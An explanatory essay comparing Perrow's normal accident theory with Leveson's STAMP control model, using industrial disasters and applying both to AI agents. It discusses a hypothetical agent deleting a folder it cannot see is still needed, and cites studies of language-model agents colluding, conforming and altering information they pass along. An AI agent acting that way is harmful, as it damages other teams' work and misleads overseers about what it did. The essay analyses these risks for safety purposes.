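# Normal accidents, interactive complexity and the controller's model of the system

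## Two explanations of accidents in complex systems

A normal accident, or system accident, happens when several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, although the people in charge could have handled each failure alone. The American sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the term in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argued that certain technologies will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later offered a different explanation, that accidents happen when whoever or whatever is responsible for keeping a process within safe limits fails to do so, often because of a mistaken picture of the process. Both argued against an older account, in which an accident is the end of a chain of events.

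### The chain of events

In the older account, something breaks or somebody makes a mistake, and each event causes the next until people are hurt or property is destroyed. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, illustrates this with a pressurised tank that bursts. Moisture corrodes and weakens the metal, the tank gives way under its operating pressure, and fragments hit whatever is nearby. In this account, prevention means interrupting the sequence. Engineers can coat or thicken the metal, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, lower the pressure as the tank ages, or hang mesh screens to stop the fragments.

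*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) presents two more vivid versions of the simple chain of events. In the domino model of H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety, one falling piece knocks over the next. In the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason, each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Since the events in these chains are mostly broken parts and human mistakes, engineers make the parts more reliable or add redundancy, meaning a second part that does the job if the first one breaks. After an operator's mistake, managers retrain or replace the operator. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, observes that this avoids a thorough overhaul of the conditions the operator worked in. Investigators can easily stop at the operator, because people under time pressure almost never follow written procedures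 to the letter, so after an accident somebody will turn out to have broken a rule. For this reason, Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), finds it unsurprising that investigators attribute 70 to 80 per cent of accidents to operator error.

The chain is a good explanation for a burst tank, and the remedies work, as Leveson grants. But it is hard to decide where a chain starts. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it, and the pilot managed to land only because he was exceptionally well prepared. US investigators and the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, traced the chain back only to the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for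 a way to prevent handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed in the same way, and 346 people died. Leveson uses the two accidents to show that settling on a convenient "root cause" can allow a similar accident to happen again.

The older account gives no rule for how far back an investigator should trace the causes of an accident, though a defender could fairly reply that McDonnell Douglas stopped too soon and that an honest investigator would have gone back as far as the design of the door. The problem is clearer in the gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, which killed at least 2,000 people. In the short version of the chain, a worker washed out some pipes, nobody had inserted a safety disk, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, and a toxic cloud spread over the town. Leveson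 adds that in the preceding years managers had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce, and that a similar leak had occurred a year earlier with milder consequences. She argues that if the disk had been in place, something else would have set off the accident. Nobody can check that claim, though the earlier leak lends it some weight. If she is right, removing the first event in the chain would have delayed the accident only briefly.

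### Reliability and safety

The usual remedies also assume that a system is safe if its parts do not fail. Leveson objects, using the example of a valve, that safety cannot be assessed one part at a time. An engineer can state the reliability of a valve by itself, because reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and whether the valve contributes to an accident depends on what surrounds it. A valve that closes whenever the power fails is probably what the designer wants on a fuel line, but the same valve, just as reliable, is dangerous on a line that carries cooling water to a hot reactor. Leveson calls safety an emergent property of the plant because it depends on how the parts act on one another.

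A system can stay safe when a component fails. On an old type of railway signal, weights dropped the arm to "stop" if the control cable broke, so the trains were safe even though the signal had failed. Making a component more reliable can also make an accident worse. A stronger tank bursts less often than a weak one, but the pressure is higher when it does burst, so the damage may be greater.

An accident in which nothing fails is more troubling. Leveson takes her example from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who described it in 1982. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into the condenser that kept the reaction from overheating. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was. One day the computer received a signal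 that the oil in a gearbox was low, so it sounded the alarm and held its settings. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the water flow. The water therefore stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the reactor's contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The software and every other component had met their specifications. A more reliable computer, or a spare running the same instructions, would have done the same thing. The design lacked a rule that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Such a rule is a safety constraint, a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to prevent a given kind of loss. Perrow's system accidents all begin with failures, but Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that parts working properly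 can also interact unsafely. Leveson therefore extends the term "system accident" to cases like the reactor. A component failure accident, by contrast, results from one or more parts failing in a way that somebody anticipated or could have anticipated.

### The vocabulary of control

Keeping a system within its safety constraints is a control problem, and Leveson describes it with terms from control theory. A household thermostat illustrates most of them. The room and its heater are the process. The thermostat is the controller, which acts on the process to keep it within limits. A controller can also be a person, a program or an organisation. The temperature sensor's readings are feedback, which is information about the actual state of the process. The thermostat also contains a process model, which is the controller's assumptions about the process.

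A thermostat's version of this model contains only the current temperature, the set temperature, and perhaps a rule or two about how temperature changes. If the sensor reads 17 degrees and the setting is 20, the thermostat turns the heater on. It updates the model with each new reading and turns the heater off at 20 degrees. An air traffic controller needs a far larger model, called a mental model when a person holds it. But Leveson argues that it must contain the same kinds of information: the current state of the process, the relationships that must hold among its variables, and the ways it can move from one state to another.

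The model is one of four conditions for control that Leveson adopts from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to find out what state it is in. These conditions can fail without anything breaking. If the thermostat's sensor is in sunlight, it may read 23 degrees while most of the room is at 16. The heater then stays off, which is correct according to the model, but the room is cold. Delay has a similar effect, because a heater takes time to warm the air and the readings lag behind.

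Controllers usually have controllers of their own. In an oil refinery, software adjusts the valves, operators supervise the software, managers supervise the operators, and regulators supervise the company. Each level sets limits for the one below and depends on reports from it. Leveson calls this hierarchy a control structure and holds that every level needs a process model. The refinery manager's model would cover things like how well crews have maintained the safety equipment and how much training the workforce has had. An operator who supervises software needs two models, one of the refinery and one of how the software behaves.

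### Perrow and Leveson

Perrow (1925–2019) studied organisations and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate the one at Three Mile Island. People at the time usually blamed accidents on faulty machines or careless operators, but the reports he read convinced him that the problem went much deeper. He joined Yale in 1981, published *Normal Accidents* early in 1984, and brought out a new edition in 1999 with an afterword on the disasters that had happened since the first.

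Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill made the book's reputation. *Accidents, Normal* counts none of the four as a true system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes in every one. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a notice of the new edition, was therefore too generous in holding that they had confirmed the book's warnings perfectly.

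Perrow claims that some combination of failures will eventually get past every safeguard in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that those in charge neither expect nor readily see. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be very rare.

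Leveson came from computer science. She recalls that in the first week of her first faculty job, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned about a "software safety" problem on a torpedo project, and she agreed to look into it although she knew nothing about the subject. By about 2000 she had decided that safety engineers were using techniques devised for simpler machines without software. She presented her replacement, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in the journal *Safety Science* in 2004 and later in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. According to STAMP, accidents happen when a control structure does not enforce the safety constraints, often because a controller's process model does not match the process.

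Perrow attributes the danger to kinds of technology, some of which he thought society should abandon. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute it instead to particular designs, whose complexity and coupling engineers can usually choose.

### Controllers with a partial view

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who normally stayed to see them closed, had gone up to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light, so he assumed they were shut. Earlier, other people had settled the design of the ship, the layout of the harbour and the timetable, each without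 knowing how their decisions affected the others'. Leveson comments that all of them decided reliably, given the information they had. Elsewhere she writes that it is difficult, if not impossible, for any individual to judge whether a decision is safe when its safety depends on what people in other departments decide.

An AI agent can be in the captain's position. An agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools that change something in the world. It is therefore a controller, and Leveson's requirement applies to any controller, human or automated. Its process model consists of what its training, its instructions and the output of its tools have given it.

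An agent told to cut a company's storage costs might delete a folder that nobody has opened for a year. Costs fall and no error appears. But another team's recovery procedure may read that folder only after an outage, or a colleague may have pointed a new program at it that morning. As in the English reactor, no component has failed. The agent acted on the part of the system it could see while other people and programs were changing the rest. Perrow's theory implies that in some systems no amount of checking beforehand would have been enough, while Leveson's implies that a designer could usually have worked out what the agent needed to know and given it a way to find out.

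### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical results can establish what any controller, whether a person or a program, must contain to do its job well, but only under assumptions that a real plant or company may not meet. Accident reconstructions supply details the mathematics leaves out, such as who could see what, and when. They are a poor guide to how often particular conditions lead to accidents. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, and *Accidents, Normal* complains that no one then investigates the plants that had A and B and no accident.

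Comparative and field studies, of refineries, nuclear forces and aircraft carriers among others, can test whether complex and tightly coupled systems have more accidents, provided that researchers classify the systems before counting the accidents. In an experiment, a researcher can vary one thing, such as the quality of the feedback, and observe how people or AI agents operate a simulated system, but the simulation will be far simpler than a real system. Engineers can use a hazard analysis, done before anything has gone wrong, to list what a controller would have to know, but not to estimate how likely a given controller is to know it. Incidents in live systems are the most direct evidence of what AI agents do outside the laboratory, but the public mostly hears of the ones that a company or a user has chosen to report.

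## Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable

Perrow argues that some accidents will get past every safeguard because any part of a system can fail and, in some systems, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for. If such a system also has little slack, he argues, the effects spread before anyone understands them.

### The missed job interview

Perrow introduces the idea with an everyday story, which Psych Safety's page on *Normal Accidents* summarises. Someone has a job interview, but the coffee pot cracks, and in the rush they lock the car keys inside their home. The spare key is out on loan, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, the bus drivers are on strike and taxis are scarce, so they miss the interview.

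Perrow sorts the things that can fail into six kinds, abbreviated as DEPOSE: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. The book-summary site Lifeclub applies these categories to the story. The lock that lets a door close on the keys is a design failure, and the dead generator is an equipment failure. Allowing no extra time is a procedural failure, forgetting the keys is an operator's error, and the strike is an environmental failure.

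Each failure was trivial and each had a backup. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow therefore blames the way things were connected that morning, and the tight coupling between them, rather than any one failure. On most days nobody notices any connection between a coffee pot and a borrowed key. The person should have left an hour earlier, and this fits the theory because an extra hour is slack. It would have helped with almost anything that went wrong, whereas a better coffee pot would have prevented only one of the failures.

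### Interactions nobody planned

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to a familiar sequence, or if people can plainly see it even though nobody planned it. A crane operator whose cable snaps above a boiler knows at once what will happen. Complex interactions, in the definition HuffPost quotes, are unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected, and are "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". Most interactions are linear even in a complex system, so linear and complex systems differ in degree. Perrow also separates complexity from sophistication, counting the production of fighter aircraft as linear and a university as complex.

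In *Accidents, Normal*, his own encyclopedia entry on the theory, he lists eight features of complex systems and their linear opposites:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Common-mode connections (several parts depend on one) | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
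| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls that serve several purposes and interact | Separate controls with one purpose each |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

The accident on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows how parts of a system with separate jobs can affect each other only because they are next to each other. Travelling up the Mississippi near New Orleans, the ship grazed a sunken wreck that some charts put in the wrong place and too deep. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew, who had felt only a slight jar, fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions,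 and shut it again, believing that the oil was still giving off explosive gas. The explosions actually came from three small gas tanks stored behind the door, which had burst in the heat.

Common-mode connections defeat backups. In the interview story, buses and taxis look like two independent ways of getting across town, but one strike affects both. Feedback loops carry a disturbance back to where it began, for example when a chemical plant saves fuel by using waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one. (This is a different sense from Leveson's "feedback", which is information that reaches a controller.)

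When information is indirect, operators have to infer what they cannot observe. At one chemical plant, operators starting up the process lowered the pressure of the fuel gas and judged the effect by the temperature at the outlet of a reformer, a furnace in which gas reacts. After a serious failure, the engineers learned that over part of the pressure range the surplus fuel passed through unburned and left that temperature unchanged. An operator could therefore read the right dial correctly and still get the pressure wrong.

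### Little slack, and the meaning of "normal"

Perrow's second list describes tight coupling. The process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method leads to the product. There is little slack in supplies, equipment and staff, and any buffers or substitutes must be designed in. In a loosely coupled system, people can often find a substitute on the spot. According to an Ohio University course review of the book, coupling is loose if events are slow compared with human thinking.

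Perrow says explicitly that "normal" does not describe how often such accidents happen. He compares them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a note on an aviation accident, objects to the claim that system accidents are inevitable. It argues that complexity and coupling are states, and a state cannot produce an event without some other event to set it off. Perrow can answer that everyday failures supply those events. Suppose a plant has one chance in 1,000 of a system accident each year. The chance that a hundred such plants all get through ten years without one is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. That chance keeps falling towards zero as the years pass, so an accident somewhere in the industry becomes nearly certain even though it is rare at any one plant.

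That reasoning assumes a constant yearly risk. If engineers halved the risk every ten years, one plant's total risk would be only about 2 per cent, however long it ran. Perrow's conclusion therefore holds for a system whose characteristics change too slowly or not at all. At first he was less guarded. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he wrote that normal accidents cannot be prevented, and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear plants within five years.

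### The chart

Perrow combined complexity and coupling in a chart with two axes. Four of his examples show how it works:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

If part of a dam gives way, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. The dam is tightly coupled, but this is a component failure accident. An assembly line is also easy to understand, and a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. A university has many unexpected interactions, some of them welcome, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has unexpected interactions like a university and is tightly coupled like a dam. Perrow expects system accidents only in that corner of the chart.

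Other scholars sometimes classify a system differently from Perrow. His chart lists assembly lines as loosely coupled, but Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls them tightly coupled because one breakdown can stop the whole line. Both positions are defensible, since a stoppage spreads quickly but usually hurts nobody and leaves time to fix it. The chart has no scale to settle the disagreement.

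A system's complexity and coupling can also change. In Perrow's account of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, the captain had to catch high water at a Welsh port or wait five days, so he went through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours. He met fishing boats and turned too late, and the tanker spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow comments that the pressure to arrive had made the system more complex and tightly coupled by reducing the slack and bringing the ship closer to hazards.

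### Central or local authority

Tightly coupled systems need central authority because events move fast through fixed steps, only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole, and an operator who improvises can disturb parts that he or she cannot see. Complexity, however, requires local authority, because small failures combine in ways that no manual covers, and the people nearest to them are most likely to notice something odd. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex therefore needs operators who obey at once but also feel free to disregard the manual. Perrow writes that he and his colleagues recognised the need for both but "could not find a way to have both". He found that designers and managers generally leaned towards central control, and he worried that society might accept authoritarian organisations in order to keep such systems running.

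Loosening the coupling also has a drawback. In the 1981 article, Perrow described the American nuclear industry as tightly coupled inside each plant and loosely coupled between plants, so a warning from one plant could fail to reach another. But if every plant, laboratory and manufacturer had been "wired together", as he put it, the volume of signals would have overwhelmed them all.

### The dispute about redundancy

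Engineers usually guard against failure by adding backups. Perrow argues that a backup is another part that can fail or interact with the others, and that designers provide backups only for the troubles they have thought of. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had concluded that engineers were causing common-mode failures by adding complexity, often in an attempt to prevent them. On one of the Ranger probes to the moon, a short circuit in a safety device drained the power supplies before the craft arrived.

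The clearest case is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues retell the Fermi accident and agree with Perrow about redundancy, but they reject his conclusion, arguing that he considers no other engineering remedy. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, loosen the coupling, or fit interlocks that make a dangerous sequence impossible. Even cheap measures, such as colour-coded wires with connectors that fit only one way, reduce wiring errors. Such measures often make a system simpler. Their main example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how the sectors affect one another, and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers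 to correct their mistakes.

Perrow considered more than redundancy, although he has been charged with considering nothing else. He gives air traffic control as an example and proposes redesigning some systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled. How far such redesign can go, and what it sacrifices, remains in dispute. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals. Perrow reports that Canadian reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Some coupling is also inherent in the process. As the Ohio University review points out, fission products in any power reactor go on releasing heat for days after the chain reaction stops, and that heat has to be removed.

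Dulac and colleagues make a better argument with the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without foreseeing every way a ship might sink. A catastrophe can therefore be preventable even when nobody can predict the interaction that leads to it. This kind of protection requires slack, because passengers need time to reach the boats, and Dulac and colleagues concede that deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of efficiency is partly a political question.

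### Perrow's qualifications and his policy

Perrow later conceded in *Accidents, Normal* that most systems avoid complexity if they can and become more linear over time. The jet engine, for instance, is less complex than the piston engine it replaced. He also accepted that engineers might eventually make nuclear plants highly reliable.

He also changed his mind about the year 2000 computer problem, the fear that programs storing years as two digits would fail together. According to Princeton University Press, the 1999 edition treated it as the "quintessential" normal accident. Many systems did fail, but the failures stayed separate. Perrow gave much of the credit to repairs made beforehand, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He now believed that his theory suited single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, better than the loose connections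 between them, where people can often work around a failure.

Perrow classed Bhopal and Chernobyl as avoidable, then asked why there had been only one Bhopal when hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a similar disaster. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions needed for a catastrophe, such as an unwarned population nearby and wind blowing toward it, never came together. A catastrophe therefore takes even more coincidence than a system accident.

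Perrow's recommendations depend on how much harm a rare accident could do and to whom. He distinguishes operators, other workers and passengers, bystanders, and future generations, and gives most weight to people who never agreed to the risk. He wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. For other systems, he recommended smaller operations, looser coupling, sites away from cities, and rules that make companies pay for their accidents. A reviewer in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) admired the analysis but found the economics vague, because Perrow admitted that abandoning nuclear power would cause serious disruption but weighed that disruption only impressionistically. *A web of disasters waiting to occur*, a Times Higher Education review of a later book, describes his argument for spreading out people, hazardous materials and economic power, and gives the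 example of the 2003 blackout, in which the failure of one Ohio company cut off electricity to 50 million people.

### Would a better operator escape?

Some of Perrow's argument depends on the limits of human operators. American utilities were sending the nuclear regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and he asked how operators could remember such material for years and recall it in an emergency. A computer program could store every report. People also settle on an explanation early. The Ohio University review describes how operators make a tentative guess, see a few results that agree with it, and forget that it was a guess. Later readings that contradict it then seem mysterious instead of serving as clues. Skilled people also leave and take their knowledge with them, as an engineer at the plant with the reformer feared. Perrow wrote that a system needing "superhuman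 operators" to stay within safe limits needed modification.

An AI operator could have human biases even if its better memory, wider view and quicker reactions made it look like the superhuman operator. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents in companies, cites studies in which agents built on language models conformed to one another, deferred to authority, and altered information as they passed it along.

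Other premises, most clearly the one about indirect information, do not depend on who is operating the system. At NORAD, the North American air defence command, a circuit continuously sent command posts a routine message in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to other numbers, including 2. Operators knew what they had told the equipment to send but had no display of what it sent. Someone who thought faster would have known no more from the same displays. The staff recognised the false alarm because satellites and radar, which did not depend on the chip, showed no missiles. NORAD later changed the message format and installed monitors. This supports Leveson's view that designers can supply the missing information, though here they did so only after the alarm.

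Unforeseen interactions are harder for two reasons. The first is that there are too many combinations for a human to check. If a plant has 1,000 parts that can fail and an accident needs four of them to fail together, there are about 41 billion combinations. A computer might work through them all, but the second difficulty is that its model would have to contain the connections that matter, and people may not recognise these beforehand. Nobody had reason to treat the tanker's pump room as a path from the cargo to the engines before the wreck tore the hull where it did, and somebody had put the gas tanks behind the door for convenience.

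Downer argues that system accidents are unpredictable in principle for a related reason. Beforehand, the small failures that combine are no different from countless others that come to nothing. Noticing every warning would not help much if most were harmless, because an operator who stopped the plant for each one could hardly run it. Downer adds that Perrow is too hopeful about component failure accidents. In 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Engineers had believed, from long experience and many experiments, that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them and that metal straps would contain any tear. But under certain conditions, tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join up, and an AI system that had learned everything engineers then knew would have learned the same mistaken beliefs.

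If trouble spreads in ten seconds, a program may have time to work out a response when a person does not. But the response is only useful if the system still allows it, and in a tightly coupled system that means using a valve or a spare pump that the designers included. A program might also partly ease the dilemma of central and local authority. It could in principle combine the manager's view with the operator's, provided that the details an operator notices on the spot reach it as data.

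### Interacting AI agents

Recent papers apply these ideas to AI agents that work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when agents interact, while each agent decides using only the information it can see. This combines Perrow's complexity with the partial view of the ferry captain at Zeebrugge. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cites both Perrow and Leveson, adds coupled consequences and delayed feedback. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that tests of single agents cannot predict cascading failures among many.

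*The CASE Framework* (2026) puts the claim as a formula. The risk of a group of agents is the sum of each agent's own risk, the effect of each agent on each other agent, and terms for larger combinations. Ten agents have ten individual risks and ninety effects of one agent on another, and testing them one at a time measures only the ten individual risks. The formula shows where unmeasured risk could be but does not give its size, and if the interaction terms are near zero, testing agents one at a time is enough.

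Some of the paper's details match Perrow's list closely. Agents built on the same underlying model are likely to make the same mistakes, which is a common-mode connection, so a second agent checking the first may be a poor backup. The paper's remedy is decoupling, in which companies divide agents into isolated cells so that a cascade cannot spread beyond its own cell. Like the lifeboat, this works without anyone foreseeing the cause. But the walls between cells must be complete, and the wall between the tanker's pump room and engine room was not.

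Some recent writing represents Perrow inaccurately. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, cites him for the view that failure is a "normal" behaviour of a system and that designers who had foreseen it would probably have redesigned the system. That is plausible for system accidents. But Perrow's 1981 article also described "calculated risk" accidents, which owners consider possible and decide not to prevent, and his book describes many companies that knew of a danger and went on as before.

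The evidence is weaker than the confident wording suggests. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) constructed two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare, using a method they describe as exploratory. Scenarios can show that a chain of events is conceivable and suggest what to monitor, but they cannot show that it has happened or how likely it is. *EAIR* cites a study in which collusion, conformity and similar problems arose among agents with "non-trivial frequency" despite safeguards on each agent. That is evidence of interaction, but it does not establish tight coupling, because the frequency of a problem does not show how fast it spreads or whether people could have stopped it.

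*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that Perrow's theory offers a starting place, and that applying it to a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions there. For the agent that deletes an unused folder to save money, that account would include which programs read the folder and when, whether anyone can restore it, and how long the company can run without it. If restoring the folder takes an hour and nobody needs it for a week, the deletion is a surprise in a loosely coupled system, much like a university losing a teacher. If another agent starts a recovery from that folder within seconds, the same deletion happens in a complex and tightly coupled system, like a nuclear plant.

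## Leveson's argument that accidents come from inadequate control

Leveson returns in several works to an accident at an English chemical reactor, which Kletz described in 1982, because every part of the reactor worked. The computer had let catalyst into the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It was programmed to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and holding every setting, so it kept the water at a low rate while the reaction went on producing heat. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air.

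Holding every setting after an alarm is a sensible rule for a plant that is running steadily, since conditions will probably stay much the same while somebody investigates. It can be dangerous halfway through a sequence of steps, because the rule is safe only if the plant can safely remain in every state it passes through. This reactor could not safely remain for long with catalyst inside and little water flowing.

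### Finding the missing constraint

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson derives the missing rule by starting from the accident and working down. The reactor's temperature must stay below a certain level. If the designers use a water-cooled condenser to limit the temperature, water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If they then use software to control the valves, the program must open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Each of these constraints depends on a design decision made above the programmers, so someone had to pass it down to them.

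The second constraint is worded a little loosely, because water was flowing during the accident, but too slowly. The rule about order works if the program finishes opening the water valve before it starts adding catalyst. With that order, a freeze at any point leaves the reactor either without catalyst or with full cooling. A program that only started the water first could still have frozen while the flow was low.

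Software does not have to enforce the constraint. Leveson suggests a physical interlock that stops the catalyst valve from opening while the water valve is closed. She calls this a passive control, one that keeps a system safe by its presence. Another example is a high-power outlet whose circuit runs through its protective door, so that opening the door cuts the power. An active control has to detect a dangerous condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond in time, and any of these steps can fail. Engineers still often choose active controls because they weigh less, offer more functions and work over long distances.

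An interlock also reduces what the controller's model has to include. If a mechanical device blocked the catalyst until enough water was flowing, the computer could not start the reaction without cooling, even if its model left out the connection between catalyst and water.

### The three ideas in STAMP

STAMP combines three ideas: safety constraints, control loops that contain process models, and levels of control. Leveson treats constraints, rather than events, as the basic unit of explanation. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, an investigator following the chain of events could have stopped at the O-ring, a seal that let hot gas escape from a rocket joint. Leveson begins with the constraint that the gas must stay inside the joint. She then asks why engineers chose this design, why nobody found the flaw during development, and why managers went ahead with the launch although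 seals had eroded on earlier flights and engineers were worried about cold weather.

STAMP still covers broken parts. When a part breaks, the investigator asks why inspections, safety margins or spare parts did not prevent the failure or limit its effects.

Leveson thinks that constraints have become harder to identify since computers took over control. The strength of materials limits how complicated a mechanical device can be, but nothing similar limits a program, so engineers can easily write software whose behaviour they cannot work out for all conditions. She calls this the curse of flexibility. She also thinks it is misleading to say that software fails, since a program is a design and does not wear out. In most accidents that involve software, the program does what its developers intended, as the reactor's program did.

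### What a controller must know

The second idea is the control loop, which must meet Ashby's four conditions by having a goal, a means of acting, a model and a way of observing. The need for a model rests on a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby that holds only under certain assumptions. In STAMP, the goals include the safety constraints. The reactor's computer could act on the process through both valves, and its sensors reported faults. But its goals did not include matching the cooling to the catalyst, and its model did not connect the two.

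The table applies Leveson's three kinds of process-model content to the reactor's computer and to the AI agent that deletes unused folders to save money.

| A model must contain | Reactor computer | Agent deleting folders |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships that must hold | Enough water flows whenever catalyst is in the reactor | Every recovery procedure can find the files it reads |
| Current state | Valve positions, temperature, whether catalyst has gone in | Which programs read the folder, whether a recovery is running |
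| Ways the state can change | The reactor heats up unless the water flow rises | Someone may connect a new program to the folder at any time |

An agent can easily collect some of the current state, such as when someone last opened the folder. The relationships are harder to collect, because a recovery procedure that runs only after an outage does not appear in ordinary usage records.

The model must also cover the means by which the controller observes and acts. TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, uses the round-trip time of a signal to calculate the distance to another aircraft. It gets altitude from altimeters that may be inaccurate, and it relies on pilots, who may follow its advice late or not at all. A design that assumed perfect readings and immediate compliance would give bad advice even if it modelled aircraft motion correctly.

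A controller that works alongside another controller also needs a model of that controller. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their approach chart identified by the letter R. When a pilot typed R into the flight computer, it selected a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. The crew understood flying well enough, but they did not understand how the computer labelled beacons, which required the pilot to type all four letters of Rozo. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), expects AI to make such problems worse in process plants, where operators already spend more time supervising automated controllers than working the process directly.

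The requirement also applies to software that only advises people. Leveson argues that people act on the advice, so a wrong model in the program can still lead to an accident. She therefore disagrees with developers who sometimes argue that such software is not critical to safety because a person makes the final decision.

A controller's model also has to account for delays. A valve may take time to respond to a command, the process may take time to respond to the valve, and a sensor may report only at intervals. Because of the first two delays, the controller has to predict when it will need to act. Because of the third, it has to estimate whether its last action has taken effect yet. A ship's course changes some time after the rudder moves, so a helmsman who expects an immediate response turns the wheel too far and has to correct again. When the agent deletes folders, the saving appears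 at once, but the harm may appear only after the next outage.

People used to get much of this information by standing near the machine. Leveson borrows an example from Richard Cook, who studied how operators work with complex systems. The flicker of a needle in a train's cab showed the driver that the engine valves were moving, that the gauge was connected and that the needle was not stuck. Remote controls removed these clues, and designers had to decide in advance what to display. Leveson points out that designers who did not foresee a situation probably did not foresee what an operator would need to know in it. This is close to Perrow's argument about indirect information. It applies strongly to AI agents, which generally have no information about the process beyond what their tools report.

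### Levels of control

The third idea is the control structure, a hierarchy of controllers. Leveson usually draws two hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it, with connections between them. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what it assumed about maintenance and flying conditions, and airlines have to tell the manufacturer how the aircraft behaves in service.

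The fastest report a controller can get is not always the most accurate. In Leveson's analysis of a public water supply in Ontario, the utility can check for contamination quickly by measuring the chlorine left in the water. Testing samples for bacteria gives a better indication but takes longer, so the utility needs both. Higher levels of control often work more slowly still. A safety standard can take years to write or change, and by then it may describe technology that companies no longer use. The usual remedy is to let lower levels decide, because they learn sooner what is happening, but they see less of the whole system.

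### How a model goes wrong

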